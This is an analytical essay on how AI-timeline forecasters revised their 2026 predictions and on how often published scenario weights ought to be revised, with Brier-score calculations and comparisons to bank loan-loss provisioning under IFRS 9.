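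The forecast dates moved later during 2025. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median was 2030 for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder. By January 2026, his median for the Automated Coder itself was early 2032. He and his colleagues had built a new forecasting model and had come to think that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed. After press coverage of the longer timelines, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings about how much their forecasts had changed.

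Then the dates came forward again:

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates of how much AI speeds up coding |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change in unusual detail. METR had revised its measurements of AI's time horizon, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That cut removes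 about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months on a simple exponential trend. His impression of one model therefore accounts for more than a third of his revision of about a year and a half, and that impression is harder for an outsider to check than METR's data.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The inputs are soft enough to move the answer by years:

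| Uplift now | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted) | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | April 2030 |

Kokotajlo's published median of November 2027 came from a fuller model, in which automation feeds back into the pace of research. Estimates based on uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizon all gave about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the inputs were independent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

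The August forecasts also predict something different from the earlier ones. The authors had never settled what they were predicting, so some forecast when the milestones would actually arrive and others forecast when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. From August, all forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This change alone can bring a date forward, and nobody has published how much of the summer's revision it explains.

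### Weights on methods

The August forecast is a weighted mixture of the three methods, with each author choosing their own weights. Ajeya Cotra built a well-known forecast this way in 2020. Her report on "biological anchors", usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world. She put 5% on the amount a human brain performs while growing up, 10% on the amount that all of evolution performed, and 10% on an estimate based on the human genome. She put another 65% on three estimates for large neural networks, with 20% for training on short tasks, 30% for medium tasks and 15% for long tasks. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six were wrong.

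The mixture put the median at about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. By Bayes' rule, that increase requires evidence about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, or nearly five decibans. Rapid AI progress in those two years was only part of the reason for the change. She had also settled on a somewhat lower bar for "transformative", which made the threshold easier to reach by 2036, and she had corrected a mistake in the original forecast by giving more weight to training on short tasks.

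### November's surprise

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on AI progress inside Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as in earlier years, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised the researchers, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance.

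They revised their forecasts at once. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. That is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Now all the authors thought it likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

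Several simple methods supported the new date. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that AI company staff report gave mid-2028. Among the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because that implied slower growth.

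The strength of the evidence is disputed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it could help competitors. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. At the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic would be advancing only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its own contribution would be a speedup of about 1.2 times, which would hardly have been a shock.

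Critics have attacked the revision from both sides. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it was in the right direction but months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own pace. If so, forecasters were slow to update the August number, and the METR report merely prompted them to catch up. He also worries that some forecasters have now gone too far, and puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these forecasts rest on tidy benchmark tasks. Data on OpenAI's use of its own models show that the length of real work they could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

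Kokotajlo revised his forecast three times in 2026, each time to an earlier date. Repeated revisions in the same direction are one sign of a forecaster who updates too slowly. Under the simplest kind of partial updating, each revision would also be smaller than the last. The second revision was smaller than the first, at about seven months compared with about a year and a half, but in November his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved a year or more earlier. Three revisions are too few to show a habit, especially since the 2025 revisions had moved the date later.

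### What the revisions are worth so far

None of these revisions has a final score, but we can calculate how much each one could help or hurt. The penalty below is how much the old probability would add to the expected Brier score on a yes-or-no question if the new probability were right. The new probability would add the same amount if the old one were right.

| Forecaster and event | Old weight | New weight | Penalty | When a score is possible |
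|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zandi: productivity boon | 15% | 10% | 0.0025 | No deadline |
| Vanguard: AI disappoints | about 35% | 30% | 0.0025 | Mid-2030s |
| Cotra: transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 0.04 | 2036 |
| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder by the end of 2029, January to August 2026 | about 50% | almost 90% | about 0.16 | End of 2029, or sooner if it arrives |

Kokotajlo's revision put about 64 times as much at stake as either economist's. Readers would be badly served by keeping his January number if he is right, or by adopting his new one if he overreacted.

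Until the outcomes are known, the best available test of a revision is whether later evidence moved in the same direction. By that test, Kokotajlo and Lifland did well to shorten their dates in April and August, because METR's November estimate supported still earlier dates. Lengthening them in 2025 looks like a move in the wrong direction. Lifland's median went from 2030 to early 2032 and back to January 2030, so someone who had kept the original figure would have been closer to his later view throughout. He may still have been right to lengthen it given what he knew in 2025. The test is also weak, because METR's estimate may itself prove too high.

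A reader asked the forecasters whether another year of data should make them less uncertain. They replied on the AI Futures Project blog that uncertainty should shrink on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily grow in a particular year, especially if progress turned out slower than expected. This restates the movement test, and it means that one year of large revisions is not enough to show that the forecasters are doing something wrong.

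Under the November forecast, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably exist by the end of 2027, so the forecast can be tested soon. But it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues urge the industry to pause, and if companies do, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

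## Should weights be held fixed between scheduled updates?

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts five days after METR published its November report. A publisher that waited for its next scheduled edition in January would have kept its old weights in print for two more months. There are respectable reasons to hold weights fixed between editions, but most of them justify less than they seem to.

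### Reasons to wait

Fixed weights make reports easier to compare. If a publisher changes its weights every few weeks, two government departments may use different versions without noticing, and a reader can't tell whether they disagree about growth or only downloaded the forecast on different days. But the weights can change as long as the scenario descriptions, deadline and panel stay the same. Departments that want a common number can agree to use the January edition, even if the publisher has updated it since.

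Waiting also guards against overreaction to weak evidence. A startling benchmark score may turn out to be a measurement error, and by January the publisher will know. But if there is a one-in-three chance of an error, the publisher can allow for it now by changing the weights less. Even if it changes them too much, its expected Brier score will be better than if it had left them alone, unless the change is more than twice as large as it should be. Waiting also risks underreaction, because in January the staff will face a year's news at once. That news may add up to strong evidence, and people tend to underreact to strong evidence.

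Repeating the full survey every month would also demand too much of the experts' time. The 121 experts in Karger and colleagues' survey spent an average of eight hours each, or about 970 hours in total. But the weights are only three of the numbers each expert supplied. A short follow-up could ask for those three again and leave the forecasts of growth, employment and wealth until the next full survey.

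The last reason for holding weights fixed is accountability. A forecaster who revises constantly can always point to some version that turned out right, but if they publish 20% and leave it there, critics can hold them to that number. That justifies keeping old forecasts on record, but not continuing to believe them.

### Keeping a record and standing by it

If a publisher gives rapid progress a 20% chance in January 2026 and leaves that figure on its website without comment, it is saying both that this was its estimate in January and that it is its estimate now. Most readers will take the figure as the current estimate. That may be wrong by July, even though the figure will remain an accurate record of the January estimate.

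The first statement needs only an archive of each set of weights, with its date, its scenario descriptions and the reasons for any change. Anyone can then score both the January forecast and the whole series, so the publisher can't take credit for its best version and ignore the others. Without the reasons, readers have to guess why the weights changed, as they did when Moody's cut its "productivity boon" weight.

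A publisher that lacks the resources for a review before January can print "set in January 2026, not reviewed since" beside the weights to avoid endorsing a number it no longer trusts. But if its staff already believe the probability is 40%, that label is evasive, because they have done the review and are withholding the result.

### What waiting costs

The cost of waiting depends on how fast the evidence moves. Suppose the probability it supports drifts by 3 percentage points a month (as a standard deviation), up or down, and the publisher's weight was exactly right when it set it. A sound forecaster's successive changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add. After t months the expected squared gap between the printed weight and the warranted one is

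0.03² × t = 0.0009t

That squared gap is also the expected Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question. Its average over the T months between reviews is 0.0009 × T ÷ 2.

| Time between reviews | Average penalty | Penalty just before the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| 3 months | 0.0014 | 0.0027 |
| 6 months | 0.0027 | 0.0054 |
| 12 months | 0.0054 | 0.0108 |

These are small numbers. Even the annual figure is only a third of the gap the Forecasting Research Institute once reported between superforecasters and the best language models. If the evidence always changed this slowly, an annual review would be defensible.

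If one piece of news warrants moving the weight by 20 percentage points, the penalty is 0.04 until the publisher updates the weight, more than seven times the average penalty from a year of drift. If the news arrives halfway through the year and the publisher waits for an annual review, the year's average penalty rises by 0.02.

Augenblick and Rabin's movement rule gives a rough check on whether a drift of 3 points a month is realistic. Under the rule, a weight that starts at 20% should have an average total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of 0.16. Five years of this drift accounts for 0.054, which leaves room for a few jumps and the final resolution. Four jumps of 20 points would account for the whole 0.16, so a sound forecaster can't expect one every year. Changes over the past year have been larger than the assumed drift, however. Kokotajlo's probability of an Automated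 Coder by the end of 2029 rose by roughly 40 points in seven months, partly because he changed what he was forecasting. A drift of 3 points a month would typically produce a change of 8 points over that time. The penalty grows with the square of the drift, so at 6 points a month every figure in the table would be four times as large.

### When the review itself is unreliable

So far each review has delivered the right answer. Suppose instead that it adds a random judgement error with variance τ². An old weight that was right when set has an expected squared error of 0.0009t, and a new one has τ². Replacing the old weight pays once

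0.0009t > τ²

That happens after one month if the typical error is 3 points, nearly three months if it is 5, and about eleven months if it is 10. A publisher whose reviews are typically off by 10 points has a good case for updating annually.

The rule favors the old weight because it counts error only in new reviews. If last January's review was as error-prone as this July's, both weights have a review error of τ², but the old one also has the drift, so the new weight is more accurate from the first day.

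The publisher can also combine the two. If the old weight really was right when set, the best mixture puts a share of

drift ÷ (drift + τ²)

on the new estimate. After three months, with a typical review error of 5 points, that share is 0.0027 ÷ 0.0052, or 52%. The mixture has an expected penalty of 0.0013, compared with 0.0027 for keeping the old weight and 0.0025 for adopting the new one.

The strongest argument for a fixed calendar is that errors accumulate until the next full review when staff adjust the last published number after each month's headlines without re-estimating it from scratch. If each monthly adjustment has a typical error of 3 points, the same size as the drift, a year of adjustments does exactly as well as leaving the weight alone. If the error is 4 points, the average penalty is about 0.009, compared with 0.0054 for leaving the weight alone.

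Staff time can go into the same sum. If a publisher counts each review as costing c, in units of Brier penalty times months, the total cost per month is 0.0009T ÷ 2 + c ÷ T, which is lowest when

T = √(2c ÷ 0.0009)

If annual reviews are best for a publisher, it must value the effort of one review at about 0.065, sixteen times the value that would make quarterly reviews best. The best interval is proportional to the square root of that effort, so cutting the effort to a hundredth shortens the interval to a tenth, from a year to about five weeks.

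### Comparing the policies

This example covers a year with the same drift and one 20-point jump at an unpredictable moment. It assumes that reviews are accurate and that a named trigger prompts a review two weeks after the jump.

| Policy | Reviews | Penalty from drift | Penalty from the jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual calendar | 1 | 0.0054 | 0.0200 | 0.025 |
| Quarterly calendar | 4 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 | 0.006 |
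| Annual calendar plus trigger | 2 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 | 0.005 |
| Continuous revision (weekly) | 52 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| Automated daily forecast | 365 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

An annual calendar with triggers does slightly better than a quarterly one and requires half as many reviews. But if the publisher's list of triggers misses half of all jumps, the annual calendar's expected penalty rises to 0.015, and the quarterly calendar does better. Adding triggers to the quarterly calendar lowers its expected penalty to about 0.003, or 0.005 if the triggers miss half the jumps.

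The bottom rows look best only because the table leaves out review error. A daily forecast with a typical error of 10 points has a penalty of about 0.010, while quarterly reviews with a typical error of 5 points have a penalty of 0.009. Past a certain point, improving the reviewer's accuracy reduces the penalty more than reviewing more often does.

### What could serve as a trigger?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, offers some candidates. It models the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the three scenarios, respectively, annual growth reaches 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, and unemployment reaches 3.9%, 4.6% and 11.9%.

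The paper states explicitly that the scenarios have no probabilities attached. Its interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, reports that around 10% of surveyed Americans have views in line with the extreme scenario. Readers could easily mistake this share of people for a probability, but it doesn't mean that anyone gives the scenario a 10% chance.

What the scenarios do have is measurable inputs. All three start from the same readings in mid-2026 and follow S-shaped curves to different values in 2030. On such a curve, the logarithm of x ÷ (ceiling − x) rises by the same amount each year. The ceiling is 62.4% for the tasks AI affects, which is all cognitive work, and 100% for how widely people use it on those tasks. That is enough to work out the readings for mid-2027:

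| Indicator | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 (modest / substantial / extreme) | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 16 / 18 / 24% | 20 / 30 / 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 12 / 16 / 19% | 20 / 40 / 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 1.9 / 2.8 / 4.5% | 4 / 12 / 30% |

Almost all the divergence in economic outcomes comes after 2027, so a publisher that waits for GDP to distinguish the scenarios will wait a long time. Unemployment is also a poor trigger because the model leaves out recessions, and an ordinary one could push unemployment past the substantial scenario's 4.6% regardless of AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* similarly warns that other economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

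The inputs also have flaws. The 14% comes from use of Anthropic's model, Claude, so it could rise because Claude won customers from a rival. The 10% is a judgement. Census surveys found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment, and Korinek and colleagues lowered this because firms use AI for only some of their work. A trigger should therefore use the raw survey figure, so that the publisher cannot argue afterwards about the conversion. Anthropic also plans to release its usage data more often, as an "early warning signal".

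To revise scenario weights after observing an indicator, the publisher needs a probability for each scenario and for the observation under each scenario. Suppose it gives modest change 50%, substantial change 40% and extreme change 10%, and announces that it will revise these weights if AI affects more than 21% of tasks by mid-2027. It puts the chance of that at 5% under modest change, 20% under substantial change and 80% under extreme change. The overall chance is then 18.5%, and if it happens, the weight on extreme change rises from 10% to 43%.

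If it doesn't happen, that weight should fall to 2.5%. A publisher that revises only when the trigger fires will still be printing 10%. Its average published weight after the test is

(0.185 × 43) + (0.815 × 10) = 16%

although it started at 10%. One-sided triggers make the published weight drift upwards predictably, even when every individual revision is correct. The cure is to set a date for the test and revise on that date whichever way it comes out.

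### Letting language models do the reviewing

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that uses no human reviewers. Four leading language models from different model families forecast the chance of various disasters, and the dashboard shows the median. The institute describes it as regularly updated and close to real time. On 10 September 2026, the dashboard showed a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. In May and June, experts on the institute's human panel had answered a similar question with 0.3% for 2030 and 2% for 2050.

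Automation largely answers the objection about effort, since models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, but it makes comparison over time harder. The dashboard uses the highest-scoring models on a general index of AI capability, so the models it uses will change as companies release new ones. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If the model at 1.5% were replaced by one with a forecast of 9%, the median would rise from 6% to around 7% without any news about the world. Running both the old and new models on the day of the switch would show how much of a change came from replacing the model.

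The main evidence for trusting these numbers is ForecastBench, where a model reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026. Epoch AI says the benchmark draws its questions from prediction markets and databases of events and prices. These questions resolve often enough to reveal a forecaster's errors, but nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe by 2050 this way. Updating quickly doesn't help if the models share a mistaken assumption, because they will repeat it each time.

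AIRO's models also forecast the capability index for March 2027 (their median was 176) and how the risk would change if the index came in high. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. Forecasts like these would suit any publisher, automated or not, because readers would know in advance roughly how much a strong result should worry them.

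### How banks handle the same choice

Banks have faced this problem since 2018, when the accounting standard IFRS 9 began requiring them to set money aside for loan losses they expect. Most calculate the loss under several economic scenarios and weight the results, as the invented publisher does with growth.

Some banks keep the weights and redraw the scenarios. Lloyds Banking Group's *Q1 2026 Interim Management Statement* (2026) gives expected losses of £2,588 million in its upside scenario, £2,982 million in the base case, £3,779 million in the downside and £5,383 million in the severe downside. Weights of 30/30/30/10 reproduce its overall figure:

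0.30 × (2,588 + 2,982 + 3,779) + 0.10 × 5,383 = £3,343 million

The same weights reproduce the December total, even though war in the Middle East had worsened the economic outlook between the two dates. Lloyds accounted for the war in its scenarios, with slower growth and higher unemployment in the base case, and took a £151 million charge for it. Moving about 6 percentage points of weight from the base case to the severe downside would have had roughly the same effect.

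Deloitte's *IFRS 9* update on the same quarter found that some British banks revised their scenarios, while others changed the weights or added a manual adjustment on top of the model.

Keeping the weights fixed is honest if the scenarios are defined by their place in the range of outcomes. Moody's Analytics' *Economic Scenarios*, a service that banks can use for these calculations, places its downside scenarios at the 75th, 90th and 96th percentiles and updates them monthly. The chance of an outcome worse than the 90th-percentile scenario is always 10%, so Moody's has to account for news by changing the scenario's contents. An AI forecaster could likewise define "rapid" as the fastest fifth of possible outcomes. Its weight would stay at 20%, and readers would follow changes in its description. Fixed weights become misleading when the publisher presents "rapid" as a fixed set of abilities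 and then edits the list without telling readers.

Supervisors have found many faults under both approaches. The European Banking Authority (EBA) examined how banks set their scenarios at the end of 2021. Its *Final Report on IFRS9 implementation by EU institutions* (2023) shows that almost all had updated them since the previous year, mostly because they expected a recovery from the pandemic, but Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The average weights were 57% on the baseline, 27% on the downside and 17% on the upside, but they varied widely, and the EBA wanted better evidence that banks gave more severe scenarios lower probabilities. It also objected to banks smoothing their estimates to keep provisions stable, since IFRS 9 requires loss estimates to reflect conditions on the reporting date.

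Writing for the British regulator, Saporta (2021) noted in *Thematic feedback from the 2020/2021 round of written auditor reporting* that some banks had raised the weights on their downside scenarios relatively late in the pandemic, with no sign of robust analysis behind the change. The weight on the most severe scenario ranged from 2% to 30% across banks. That doesn't prove the banks disagreed, because one bank's severe scenario could be far worse than another's. Putting all the weight on the most severe scenario would have raised expected losses by 3% at one bank and by 251% at another.

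Banks also needed considerable time and manual effort to test alternative scenarios. Saporta treated this as a fault to repair, not a reason to review less often. She asked banks to define the conditions under which their models stop being reliable, and to monitor for signs that the economy had reached them. Only one bank had analysed which of its models were probably no longer reliable. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the regulator was still telling banks in September 2025 to challenge how well their processes respond to changing risks.
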